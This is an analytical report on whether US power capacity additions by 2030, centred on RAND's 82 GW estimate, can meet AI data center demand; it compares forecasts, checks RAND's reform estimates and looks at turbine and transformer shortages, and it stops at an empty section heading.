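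In a review written for four environmental groups, Brooks and colleagues argue that NERC is too pessimistic. Of the new plants planned, NERC's risk analysis counts only those with signed grid connection agreements. When the reviewers also counted plants still under study, and discounted for likely withdrawals, most of the projected shortfalls in seasonal capacity disappeared.

Like RAND, they start from the queue and discount it, but their discount is smaller. They subtract only the share of past projects that developers withdrew, so a project still waiting after many years counts as a success. In PJM, 14 percent of the capacity that entered the queue from 2000 to 2019 was operating by the end of 2024, and another 8 percent was still active. Counting both raises the success rate by more than half. They also assume that 15 percent of capacity with signed agreements will drop out, which could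 be too low given PJM's experience. Developers there have abandoned about 24 GW of projects after signing since 2020, according to SemiAnalysis, largely because of permit denials, supply delays and failed financing.

FTI Consulting's and ICF's solar forecasts conflict. After the July 2025 tax law, FTI forecast only 23 GW of new solar in the eastern US through 2034. Almost a year later, ICF still expected 177 GW nationally by 2030. Both can be right only if Texas and the West build more than 150 GW in five years, so FTI probably overestimated the drop in new solar after the law.

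The law is likely to have only a small effect on RAND's figure, because solar farms add little dependable capacity. It probably lowers the figure for 2030 slightly, since SemiAnalysis expects gas additions to stay below 10 GW a year until 2028. It probably raises the figure for later years.

### What has changed since RAND gathered its data

The federal government has tried to stop old plants from closing. In an emergency, the Department of Energy can order a plant to keep running for up to 90 days, and it can renew the order. In May 2025 it issued such an order for the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, about a week before the plant was due to close. Two months later, the department's *Report on Evaluating U.S. Grid Reliability and Security* (2025) examined each region's prospects for 2030, and the department warned of widespread blackouts if coal and gas plants retired as data centers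 were being added. The orders face a legal challenge. The department has argued in court that an emergency need not be imminent, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*.

Plant owners are also changing their plans without being ordered to, as demand grows and prices rise. NERC's ten-year projection of retirements across North America fell by about 10 GW in one year, or roughly 9 percent, to 105 GW. If the 44 GW of retirements implied by RAND's figures fell by the same percentage, RAND's estimate would rise by about 4 GW. NERC collected most of its data in July 2025, so later orders could add more, up to the 22 GW that RAND calculated for delaying half of all retirements. But a delay adds to RAND's estimate only if the plant is still running in 2030, and S&P Global (2026) considers the pace of retirements uncertain. Coal capacity was also shrinking faster than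 the industry had projected in 2025, partly because aging plants can no longer produce as much.

New plants are opening faster than they did in 2025. ICF expects 68 GW of nameplate capacity to come online in 2026. The newsletter The Power Bill puts the figure at a record 86 GW, of which 93 percent is solar, batteries and wind. In many regions, additions had outpaced demand growth by the summer, according to Energy Central's summary of NERC's seasonal assessment. NERC rated no region as high risk that summer, but analysts called this a reprieve (Larson 2026, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question*). NERC's winter assessment in November again found more resources, but also pipeline and transmission limits in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England (Walton 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

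These openings raise RAND's estimate by less than their full capacity. A plant that opened in 2026 was almost certainly in the queue when RAND gathered its data, so RAND had already counted part of it. The estimate rises only if developers finish more projects than RAND assumed.

Fast-track programs could matter more. In late summer 2025, federal regulators approved programs that let MISO, PJM and SPP speed up projects needed for reliability. MISO is advancing 20.9 GW for 2027 and 2028, and SPP 13.3 GW for 2029 and 2030, according to the American Energy Alliance (2026), which advocates for fossil fuels. The total, 34.2 GW, is slightly more than RAND's entire net gain on the grid side. Many of these plants will probably be late, since SemiAnalysis estimates that a gas plant now takes at least four years to develop. If half of the capacity opened by the end of 2030 and 80 percent of that half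 were dependable, it would add about 14 GW, minus whatever RAND had already counted. Nearly all of that would be outside ERCOT, so the Texas share of the national gain is probably lower now than RAND estimated.

PJM's December 2025 capacity auction confirms RAND's view of that region. In the auction, PJM agreed to pay plant owners to have power available in the year starting in June 2027. It secured about 134.5 GW of accredited capacity, the measure RAND also uses. That left PJM with a reserve of 14.4 percent against a target of 20 percent, a shortfall of about 6.5 GW. The price hit the maximum that regulators allow, $333.44 per megawatt per day, for the second auction in a row. At that price, customers will pay about $16.4 billion for the year.

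The auction doesn't directly change RAND's figure, because rising demand, not just missing supply, can cause a shortage. Its main effect on supply by 2030 is probably to keep old plants open. Their owners can collect the high price immediately, while a developer who starts a gas plant now may not finish before 2030 and has no guarantee that prices will stay high.

Even with these changes, PJM could be badly short of power by the end of the decade. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator found that in the worst case, PJM would be unable to meet all demand on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times what its planning standard allows (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*).

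## Is 82 gigawatts enough for AI?

In February 2025, a few months before it estimated supply, RAND projected that AI data centers could require 68 GW of capacity by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, in a newsletter titled *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025). The 327 GW is four times the 82 GW that RAND expects the US to add, but it is a worldwide figure, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) makes clear. It also includes data centers that were already running, while the 82 GW counts only additions.

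RAND says its projection holds only if the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially, as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the research group Epoch AI, gives the main inputs. RAND put worldwide AI capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of 2025 and assumed growth of about 70 percent a year, a mid-range estimate of how fast chip production could rise. At that rate, capacity grows 4.9-fold in three years, from 68 GW in 2027 to 334 GW in 2030, close to RAND's figure.

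The starting point matters as much as the growth rate. RAND expected AI data centers to need another 10 GW during 2025, for a total of about 21 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI applied the same growth rate of 70 percent a year to 10 GW and got only 140 GW worldwide in 2030. At that rate, each extra gigawatt at the start adds about 14 GW to the total five years later.

RAND's projection of 327 GW is no longer much use as a forecast. Even if data centers used only half of that capacity on average, they would consume about 1,400 TWh a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects all the world's data centers, including those that don't run AI, to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

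It is less clear which demand figure RAND's capacity report compares with the 82 GW. In a September 2025 commentary, RAND warned that AI's needs alone "may well exceed" the grid's net capacity by 2030, but gave no number for those needs. systems-analysis.ru's *Assessing the Additional Power Requirements of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, a summary of the capacity report, also mentions a likely shortage without a demand figure. The 327 GW is an obvious candidate. If the US had 50 to 75 percent of the world's AI capacity, its share would be 164 to 245 GW, two to three times the 82 GW. A warning based on that comparison would need revising, but the supply estimate would not change.

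### What newer forecasts count

Newer forecasts for the US are lower, but they measure different things. EPRI and Epoch AI expect the peak capacity of AI data centers alone to grow from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) gives the installed capacity of all data centers. Grid Strategies forecasts only the growth in peak demand.

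Others forecast annual energy use. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) forecasts 649 TWh in 2030, and S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts 728 TWh. EPRI's newer study, *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues), gives both energy use and its share of the national total. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) gives a share of US power generation.

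| Source | Date | What it counts | 2030 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | February 2025 | AI, worldwide, total capacity | 327 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | AI, US, total peak capacity | over 50 GW |
| Grid Strategies | November 2025 | All data centers, US, growth in peak demand from 2025 | about 90 GW |
| S&P Global | 2026 edition | All data centers, US, annual use | 728 TWh |
| Blanford and colleagues (EPRI) | February 2026 | All data centers, US, annual use | 9–17% of US electricity (380–790 TWh) |
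| Rhodium Group | April 2026 | All data centers, US, annual use | 10–14% of US generation |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | All data centers, US, annual use | 649 TWh (range 521–843) |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | All data centers, US, installed capacity | 118 GW |
| IEA, reported by Kitson | November 2026 | All data centers, worldwide, annual use | about 1,000 TWh |

The percentages are hard to compare because forecasters disagree about how much electricity the whole country will use. The 649 TWh is 11.8 percent of the national total that Smith and colleagues took from NERC, the reliability regulator, which works out to about 5,500 TWh. EPRI's figures imply national totals of only about 4,200 to 4,650 TWh, which would make 649 TWh 14 or 15 percent.

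### Converting the forecasts to gigawatts

RAND's 82 GW is capacity that planners can count on at the peak, so the matching demand figure is how much data centers will add to the peak. An annual forecast takes two steps to convert. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average draw, and dividing that by the load factor (average draw as a share of peak draw) gives the peak:

649 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 74 GW on average

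74 GW ÷ 0.80 = 93 GW at the peak.

The load factor of 80 percent is an assumption for illustration. A steadier load would have a higher factor and a lower peak.

Smith and colleagues convert the same 649 TWh to 148 GW because they estimate the grid connection capacity data centers would request, not their peak draw. They assume data centers use about 50 percent of that capacity on average. Developers request more than they expect to draw, largely to allow for duplicate equipment and maintenance. One forecast can therefore appear in the press as 74, 93 or 148 GW.

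Installed data center capacity also exceeds actual use. BloombergNEF expects 118 GW of installed capacity and expects data centers to consume around 12 percent of US electricity in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). That share is roughly 530 to 660 TWh, depending on the national total used, or an average draw of 61 to 75 GW. BloombergNEF's 118 GW and Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh could therefore be nearly the same forecast.

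The last step is to subtract what data centers already use. Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh for 2024, so their forecast implies growth of 457 TWh, which is 52 GW on average and about 65 GW at the peak. S&P Global forecasts a higher total but less growth, from 366 TWh in 2025 to 728 TWh in 2030. That growth would add about 52 GW at the peak.

The two sources' estimates of how much electricity data centers use now differ by almost a factor of two, even allowing for a year's growth. Cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues leave out, may explain part of the gap. But S&P Global's starting figure of 366 TWh would be three quarters of the IEA's worldwide estimate for 2025, which is 485 TWh according to TechRepublic. The IEA has put the US share at about 45 percent, so S&P Global's figure looks too high, or it measures something broader.

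### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasts of power demand can start from chips or from buildings, and Smith and colleagues start from chips. They take an industry forecast of how many servers and AI chips suppliers will ship, estimate how many will still be running each year, multiply by the power each draws, and add cooling and other overhead. In that industry forecast, shipments of AI chips rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.

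This method avoids counting a project twice, because a chip can be in only one building. But it requires assumptions about how heavily the chips are used and how long they last. In the main case, servers that answer users' requests run at 20 percent of their computing capability and draw 20 percent of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30 percent increases the forecast from 649 to 782 TWh. Assuming that AI chips are retired after four years instead of five lowers it to 590 TWh, and assuming 15 percent fewer shipments lowers it to 578 TWh.

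Smith and colleagues found that recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 were as much as 50% lower than earlier ones, while forecasts of sales revenue rose, because suppliers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips. The IEA used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and forecast about 430 TWh for the US in 2030. The choice of shipment data can evidently change a forecast by 200 TWh.

EPRI starts from buildings, and its method resembles RAND's treatment of power plants. It lists data center projects and assumes that developers finish a certain share of those at each stage. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) describes three scenarios:

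| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

The low and high scenarios differ by about 400 TWh, entirely because of how many projects get finished and when. Someone who accepts RAND's low completion rate for power plants but assumes that nearly every data center will open is applying two standards, although data centers usually face fewer obstacles.

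Grid Strategies' figure is based on utilities' own forecasts, which start from what customers request. These forecasts are the most exposed to phantom loads, because a customer that asks three utilities to supply the same 1 GW campus can add 3 GW to their combined forecasts. Utilities can discount for this, but they can't easily see what a customer has requested from other utilities.

### The case that demand is overstated

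Requests have grown too fast for all of them to be real. In ERCOT, the main Texas grid, requests from large customers rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to MTS's *Power and the Grid*, an online wiki. The November figure is more than four times the total demand growth ERCOT had forecast through 2030.

There may also be too few chips. In July 2025 the consultancy London Economics International calculated that projections of US data center load in 2030 would require 90 percent of the world's chip supply, which it called unrealistic, Utility Dive reported. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, commissioned the work. The objection is sound, but it justifies cutting the projections by only a little under a third, which would lower the US share from 90 to 64 percent. That is the share of the world's AI chips, by power demand, that BloombergNEF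 expects the US to have in 2033, according to Tom's Hardware.

Many real projects will be late or fail. The research firm Sightline Climate found that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may face delays or never open, partly because power and grid equipment are limited, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. BloombergNEF found that companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined capacity of 87 GW. Developers other than Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon take 8.4 years from the start of preconstruction to completion. At that pace, a project started in 2025 would miss 2030 by more than three years.

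EPRI notes that new data centers ramp up over several years and that their peak demand is usually well below the stated maximum. The grid also limits how fast data centers can connect. BloombergNEF estimates that the most new data center demand the grid has ever connected in one year is 10 GW. At that pace, it would add 50 GW in five years, and anything more would need faster connections or power plants at the data centers.

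### The case that demand is understated

Forecasters have repeatedly raised their numbers. BloombergNEF increased its 2030 forecast by 52 percent between December 2025 and July 2026, and EPRI's 2026 projections are about 60 percent higher than its 2024 projections. But many of these increases come from new project announcements. BloombergNEF attributes most of its revision to another 101 GW of announced projects, so its forecast may include some of the speculation that skeptics complain about.

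Measured growth is better evidence. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that grid power supplied to US data centers, including those that mine cryptocurrency, rose 25 percent in 2025 to about 64.4 GW, more than S&P Global had forecast. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF also underestimated capacity in 2025. One year of 25 percent growth is consistent with the forecast by Smith and colleagues, which requires about 22 percent a year from 2024 to 2030, but it doesn't show that the industry can keep up that pace from a much larger base.

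Spending supports the same conclusion. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to raise that by 75 percent in 2026, to more than $700 billion, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that $371 billion of AI investment could buy about 10 GW of capacity worldwide. At that ratio, $700 billion would buy about 19 GW in a single year, perhaps half of it or more in the US. This is an upper estimate, since some of the money goes to other things and data centers open well after companies pay for them. Still, EPRI's lowest projection, 30 GW of AI capacity in the US by 2030, assumed that investment would grow by only 5 percent a year.

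The Berkeley Lab forecast uses data only through November 2025, so it misses most of this acceleration. It also assumes that servers handling users' requests run at only 20 percent of capability, which may be too low. The IEA finds that the power needed for each AI task is falling rapidly, but more people are using AI and energy-intensive uses such as AI agents are spreading. If agents keep existing chips busy for more of the day, electricity use will rise even if no chips are added.

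Companies also seem likely to buy more chips than the US can power. BloombergNEF built a second scenario from forecasts of AI chip sales, without energy constraints. In it, the US adds 207 GW of data center capacity from 2023 to 2033, 63 GW more than BloombergNEF expects developers to build. Walton reports that the two scenarios differ by 42 GW in 2030, so unconstrained demand that year would be about 160 GW of installed capacity.

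The IEA has revised its forecast less than the US forecasters have. Its November 2026 outlook raised its worldwide figure for 2030 from 950 TWh to only about 1,000 TWh. Yet the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* had already reported that the capacity of the largest AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months. According to the summary of the outlook in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), power grids are holding the industry back more than chips are. A low forecast can therefore reflect a shortage of power as well as a lack of customers.

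Demand in 2030 seems unlikely to fall well below the middle forecasts unless investment collapses. The highest forecasts are also doubtful, because they require developers to finish projects, and utilities to connect them, much faster than they have before.

### When 82 gigawatts would be enough

The table below converts the forecasts into growth in peak demand using the 80 percent load factor, except for the Grid Strategies figure, which is already a peak. The IEA row is based on the assumption that the US keeps 45 percent of worldwide use. The EPRI, Berkeley Lab and BloombergNEF rows measure growth from 2024 rather than 2025, so they are slightly too high for a comparison with RAND.

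| Forecast | Data centers' added peak demand by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Blanford and colleagues, low | about 28 GW |
| IEA, US share | about 33 GW |
| S&P Global | about 52 GW |
| BloombergNEF | about 49–67 GW |
| Smith and colleagues, main case | about 65 GW |
| Blanford and colleagues, high | about 86 GW |
| Grid Strategies | about 90 GW |
| Smith and colleagues, high | about 93 GW |

The S&P Global row is probably out of date. Tom's Hardware reports that S&P raised its projection by more than a third between October and April. If that increase applies to the 728 TWh, the added peak would be at least 86 GW.

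With the reserve S&P Global considers necessary for reliability, 82 GW of capacity supports about 70 GW of data centers. RAND's estimate is therefore enough for every forecast up to the Berkeley Lab main case, but only if existing plants have enough spare capacity to serve the growth in all other demand. S&P Global estimates that they have about 70 GW to spare, which roughly matches that growth.

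ICF found a surplus of only 26 GW. Adding that to RAND's 82 GW and subtracting 70 GW for other customers leaves 38 GW, enough for about 32 GW of data centers after reserves. Only EPRI's low scenario is comfortably below that limit, and the IEA's figure is about equal to it. With no surplus, the grid could support about 10 GW of data centers, less than any of the forecasts. These estimates are somewhat generous because they set aside no reserve for the other customers' growth.

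Other customers could also need more than 70 GW. Using NERC's national forecast, Smith and colleagues calculate that annual electricity use outside data centers would rise by 926 TWh from 2024 to 2030, or 106 GW on average. That is probably too high, because it implies growth of almost 4 percent a year, while EPRI expects total use, including data centers, to grow by 2 to 3.6 percent a year. NERC's forecast may well include data centers that Smith and colleagues don't expect. If so, when they subtract their own estimate of data center use from the forecast, they count the extra data centers' electricity as use by other customers.

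A forecast of total peak demand avoids the need to divide growth between data centers and other customers. The Niskanen Center expects the national peak, which reached a record 760 GW in July 2025, to grow by 103 to 197 GW by 2030. Even the low end is 21 GW more than the 82 GW that RAND estimates the grid can add, before counting any reserve. The country could meet the low end by using its spare capacity, but the high end would exceed RAND's additions and the entire surplus estimated by S&P Global combined.

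If behind-the-meter equipment cut peak demand by only a quarter of the equipment's nameplate capacity, RAND's total would fall to 70 GW, enough for about 60 GW of data centers. That total would no longer cover Berkeley Lab's main case, even with S&P Global's larger estimate of spare capacity.

So 82 GW is enough nationally if data centers add no more than about 70 GW to peak demand and existing plants can cover the growth in demand from everyone else. The first condition is plausible, though the middle forecasts leave little margin. The second is less plausible, because S&P Global's estimate of spare capacity would have to be much closer to the truth than ICF's.

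## How much more power could reforms add by 2030?

RAND estimates that a package of reforms could add 92 to 297 GW by 2030. Even the low end exceeds the 82 GW it expected the country to add under existing rules. The estimate comes from RAND's study of barriers to adding power, summarized in its June 2026 brief.

### From 66 barriers to 17

RAND's researchers drew on published literature and experts to list 66 obstacles to adding power. They kept only the 17 that could be addressed by 2030 and where the federal government could play a meaningful role. They grouped these into four clusters: slow permits, slow and costly grid connections, underused transmission lines, and rules that discourage data centers from using their own generators to help the grid.

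The two tests limit what the estimate covers. RAND's September 2025 commentary said that key upgrades to the aging grid will take at least a decade, so the 2030 test probably excludes most large rebuilding projects. The federal test tends to exclude reforms to barriers that states, counties and neighbors control, such as local opposition. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition, along with shortages of equipment and skilled labor, as a threat even to high-profile projects. State reforms could therefore add power that RAND's range leaves out.

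Fixing the 17 barriers would still leave the other 49. A developer that gets federal permits for a gas plant a year early can still lose a county zoning vote or fail to find enough electricians. The gain from fixing the 17 depends on how many projects would then run into one of the others.

### What a logic model does

RAND built a logic model for each cluster. A logic model is a planning tool, often used to evaluate public programs, that shows how an action is supposed to lead to a result. It starts with the people and organizations that would have to act (stakeholders), then lists their actions, what those actions directly produce (outputs) and the change that should follow (outcomes).

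One of RAND's proposals is wider use of surplus interconnection, which means connecting a new resource through the unused part of an existing plant's grid connection. In the rough logic model below, the proposal and its purpose are RAND's, and the details are illustrative.

| Stage | Surplus interconnection |
|---|---|
| Stakeholders | Federal regulators, grid operators, owners of existing plants, battery developers |
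| Actions | Regulators set common rules, and grid operators publish how much of each connection goes unused |
| Outputs | Developers find suitable sites and sign agreements without going through the full study process |
| Outcome | New batteries are running at existing plants by 2030, and net available capacity rises |

The model shows what has to go right, but calculating the gain in gigawatts requires estimating how much gets through each stage. Suppose existing connections have room for 100 GW of batteries. If the owners of 60 percent of that room agree to share it, developers find financing for 70 percent of the resulting projects, and 80 percent of those open by 2030, the gain is about 34 GW. Raising each share by ten percentage points increases the gain by about half, to 50 GW, which helps explain why RAND's ranges are so wide.

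### How the total adds up

| Cluster | Low | High | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting | 16 GW | 54 GW | 38 GW |
| Interconnection | 65 GW | 130 GW | 65 GW |
| Underused transmission | 0 GW | 7 GW or more | 7 GW |
| Supplemental generation | 11 GW | 106 GW | 95 GW |
| Total | 92 GW | 297 GW | 205 GW |

Both totals are plain sums of the rows above them:

16 + 65 + 0 + 11 = 92 GW

54 + 130 + 7 + 106 = 297 GW.

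Faster grid connections account for 71 percent of RAND's low total. Supplemental generation, such as backup generators at data centers, accounts for almost half of the difference between the low and high totals. RAND says the contribution from supplemental generation depends on how governments carry out the reforms and how many data centers take part.

Adding the rows is correct only if the four gains are separate. RAND's central finding is that the barriers depend on one another, so the sum could be too low or too high. Suppose 10 GW of projects in a region are stuck. Of these, 3 GW lack only a permit, 3 GW lack only a grid connection, and 4 GW lack both. Fixing permits alone frees 3 GW, and so does fixing connections alone, for a sum of 6 GW, but fixing both frees all 10 GW. An analyst who instead credits each reform with every project it helps will count 7 GW for each and report 14 GW.

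The sum is therefore too low if RAND estimated each cluster with the other barriers still in place, and too high if it assumed the other barriers were gone. The second assumption seems more likely, because RAND presents the reforms as parallel courses of action that work best together. In that case, some projects probably appear in both the permitting and interconnection rows.

The 297 GW also requires all four clusters to reach their high ends at once. RAND gives no probabilities, but a rough calculation shows how much this matters. Treat each range as a margin of error around its midpoint, and suppose that success in one cluster has no bearing on success in the others. The midpoints add up to about 195 GW, and the margins combine to

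√(19² + 32.5² + 3.5² + 47.5²) ≈ 61 GW.

The total would then be about 134 to 255 GW, a much narrower range than RAND's. In practice, success in one cluster affects the others. For example, a government that can't fix the interconnection queue will also get little from faster permits. Results near either end of RAND's range are therefore more likely than this calculation suggests, although the top of the range is too high if some projects are counted twice.

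### Can the total be added to 82 gigawatts?

RAND does not state whether the 92 to 297 GW is nameplate or accredited capacity, but its wording suggests accredited. It looked for barriers that limit "net available capacity", which is an accredited measure, and it describes the gain from supplemental generation as "effective additional capacity".

The 130 GW gain from interconnection reforms appears to be nameplate capacity rather than dependable capacity. RAND's earlier figures imply that developers have proposed about 520 GW of dependable capacity and will finish about 77 GW of it, or 15 percent. Another 130 GW of dependable capacity would raise the completion rate to about 40 percent, far above the 24 percent that developers have managed in Texas. If the 130 GW is nameplate, the rate would rise to only about 28 percent. This comparison isn't decisive, because surplus interconnection can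 bring in new projects not yet in the queue.

A cautious approach is to treat the transmission and supplemental gains as dependable, and to discount the other two by the average accreditation factor that RAND's earlier figures imply, about 51 percent:

low: (16 + 65) × 0.51 + 0 + 11 ≈ 52 GW

high: (54 + 130) × 0.51 + 7 + 106 ≈ 207 GW.

The discount is too severe if most of the new projects are batteries and gas plants, which have higher factors than solar and wind.

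RAND calls these gains "additional", and in its September 2025 commentary it added one such gain directly to its grid-side estimate. Adding the gains to the 82 GW in the same way gives a total of 174 to 379 GW. The upper figure is about half of the highest US demand on record, so part of it must be wrong or counted twice.

Customers' own equipment is one likely overlap, since it already contributes 49 GW to the 82 GW. If it supplied another 106 GW, its contribution would reach 155 GW, more than the 149 GW nameplate capacity of all the behind-the-meter equipment in RAND's first estimate. At least some of the 106 GW must therefore come from something else, such as existing backup generators or data centers that cut their demand.

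Some interconnection reforms of the kind RAND recommends have already begun, including programs that let the grid operators MISO and SPP fast-track 34 GW of new plants. A forecaster who raises the 82 GW to account for these programs and then adds RAND's full interconnection gain may count the same plants twice.

### Equipment shortages

None of the four clusters concerns equipment supply. Yet in December 2025, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues wrote that supply chains, permits and regulation limit the building of new grid infrastructure before 2030. They concluded that using existing assets more was the most practical way to add power in the near term.

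RAND examines this limit in its equipment study, published two weeks after the brief on barriers. The study covers electrical equipment for three kinds of project: plants that feed the grid, generation on customers' property, and off-grid "bridge power", which can run a data center until it gets a grid connection. RAND finds that many of the supply chains are vulnerable and that trouble buying critical equipment can hold back all three kinds of project. The study's summary doesn't estimate the gigawatts at risk, but manufacturers' backlogs and delivery times give some idea.

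Large gas turbines have the longest waits. GE Vernova, a major US manufacturer, had orders and reservations for 62 GW of gas turbines at the end of September 2025, up from 55 GW three months earlier (GE Vernova, 2025). By the end of June 2026 the figure was 116 GW, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026). Jaffe (2026) puts the backlogs of GE Vernova's main rivals at 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. The three companies' backlogs total about 220 GW, for customers around the world.

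Jaffe reports that GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the quarter when it signed 20 GW of new orders and reservations. At that pace, it would need almost ten years to deliver 116 GW. Since it is offering 2031 delivery, it must expect to produce much faster. Delivering all 116 GW by the end of 2030 would require about 26 GW a year, roughly double its recent rate.

A developer who gets a permit under a new law in 2027 and only then orders a large turbine from GE Vernova will therefore miss 2030. Reforms can add gas plants by then mainly where a developer has already reserved a turbine. Reforms could also draw turbines to the US from other countries, or from US projects that stall. Other equipment arrives sooner, such as reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines. *The Great Power Up*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives typical waits of one to three years for these engines.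 Its figure for large turbines, two to four years, now looks too short.

Data centers are also competing with utilities for gas turbines. A turbine used for bridge power helps one data center open sooner, but a utility can't install it in a plant that feeds the grid. Many of the gas plants that developers plan to build beside data centers are meant to be temporary, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), but it may be profitable to keep them once they are running.

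Turbine makers depend on scarce materials too. Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah (2026) warn in *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* that the US relies on China for yttrium, a metal in the heat-resistant coatings on turbine blades. If China restricted exports, even customers who have already paid could wait longer.

### Transformers

Solar farms and batteries don't need turbines, but they do need transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Power plants use transformers to raise the voltage of their output before sending it over long-distance lines, and data centers use them to lower the voltage.

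*Chapter 14* of The Machine Behind AI, an online book without a named author, reports that waits in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up units that power plants use. It also reports that US factories make only about 20 percent of the power transformers the country needs. Foley & Lardner's range of one to three years fits these averages. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Factory, Not the Queue* (2026) reports that the wait for the largest units can reach four years.

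With a 144-week wait, a plant owner has to order a transformer by about March 2028 to receive it by the end of 2030, and earlier to leave time for installation. A four-year wait would put the deadline at the end of 2026. Most plants can therefore still get transformers in time to open in 2030, but reforms that take effect in 2028 or later will come too late for many of them.

RMI reports that power transformers cost about 75 percent more than in 2019 and that the cost of power-line cables has doubled. An AI company that can earn large sums by opening a data center early will probably pay these higher prices, but a solar developer with a thin margin may cancel its project.

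Shaping Tomorrow argues that factories have replaced permits and the interconnection queue as the main constraint on new power. Whether that holds for a given project depends on when the developer orders equipment. Many companies used to order only after settling the main parts of a design, a practice that Fortune (2026) describes as out of date in an article on the transformer maker Hitachi Energy. The arithmetic supports ordering earlier, though a manufacturer naturally likes early orders.

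Suppose a project needs three years for its permits and grid connection and 2.8 years for its transformer. The two steps take 5.8 years if the developer waits for approval before ordering the transformer, but only three if the developer orders it at the start. If reforms cut the approvals to one year, the developer who waits saves two years, while the developer who orders early saves only 0.2 years, because the transformer still takes 2.8.

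Reforms therefore help most where developers can't afford to order expensive equipment for a project that might never be approved. The reforms also make ordering early less risky. Faster permits may make little difference to a large AI company that has already bought its transformers.

In April 2026 the White House tried to address the shortage by classifying grid hardware as a supply-chain risk to national defense and invoking the Defense Production Act, according to Shaping Tomorrow. That law lets the president direct orders and money to industries the government considers essential. But new factories take years to build and staff, so most of the benefit will probably come late in the decade.

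Equipment shortages affect RAND's four clusters unequally. Faster permits mostly help new plants, which need the full set of equipment. Surplus interconnection, which lets a new plant share an existing plant's connection as long as their combined output stays within its limit, requires less equipment. GridLab's *Surplus Interconnection* (2025) explains that most grid operators allow this only if the new resource requires no upgrades to the surrounding network. A developer can therefore avoid waiting for some of the scarcest transformers. Backup generators already at data centers need the least new equipment, although replacing diesel units with cleaner ones requires ordering more.

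Power lines are in between. Equipment that lets existing lines carry more power is usually quicker to install than a new line. New lines are also subject to shortages, with high-voltage direct-current cables now taking more than 24 months to obtain, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*.

### How much could be running by 2030?

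The US can probably build enough to reach the low end of RAND's range. RAND's original estimate implies 151 GW of nameplate capacity from new grid plants by 2030. If the permitting and interconnection gains are also in nameplate capacity, adding them raises the total to 232 GW at the low end and 335 GW at the high end. ICF already forecasts 445 GW of new capacity from 2026 through 2030. Two thirds of that is solar and batteries, which the turbine shortage doesn't affect.

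That comparison also makes it harder to attribute the gains to reform. If ICF is right, developers will build more than RAND's best case for these two clusters, and at least some of the gains RAND credits to new policies would happen without them. ICF's forecast implies that dependable capacity will grow by about 112 GW after retirements, 79 GW more than RAND's 33 GW for the grid side. Some of the difference may be equipment that RAND counts behind the meter.

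The 79 GW is a reasonable upper limit for what permitting and interconnection reforms could add to RAND's estimate by 2030, and the discounted low end, 41 GW, is a reasonable lower figure if the reforms take effect in 2027. Adding the low-end estimate for supplemental generation, 11 GW, brings the total to roughly 50 to 90 GW of dependable capacity. Better use of existing power lines might add a few more GW. If the main rule changes slip to 2028, the total could easily fall below 50 GW because transformers ordered after approval would arrive in 2030 or 2031.

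Adding far more than 90 GW would depend on data centers' own generators and their willingness to use less power when demand peaks, because new plants can't come online fast enough. Reaching 150 GW, for example, would take about 70 GW from these two sources, more than six times RAND's low estimate for them. The full 297 GW is not realistic for 2030.

Even 50 GW would make a large difference to AI companies. Under ICF's low estimate of spare capacity, RAND's 82 GW leaves 38 GW for data centers after other customers' growth. Once planners set aside a reserve, that is enough for about 32 GW of data centers. Another 50 GW would raise the 38 GW to 88 GW, enough for about 75 GW of data centers after the same reserve. That would cover the 65 GW of growth in Berkeley Lab's main forecast.

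## Why does connecting a power plant take years, and what would speed it up?

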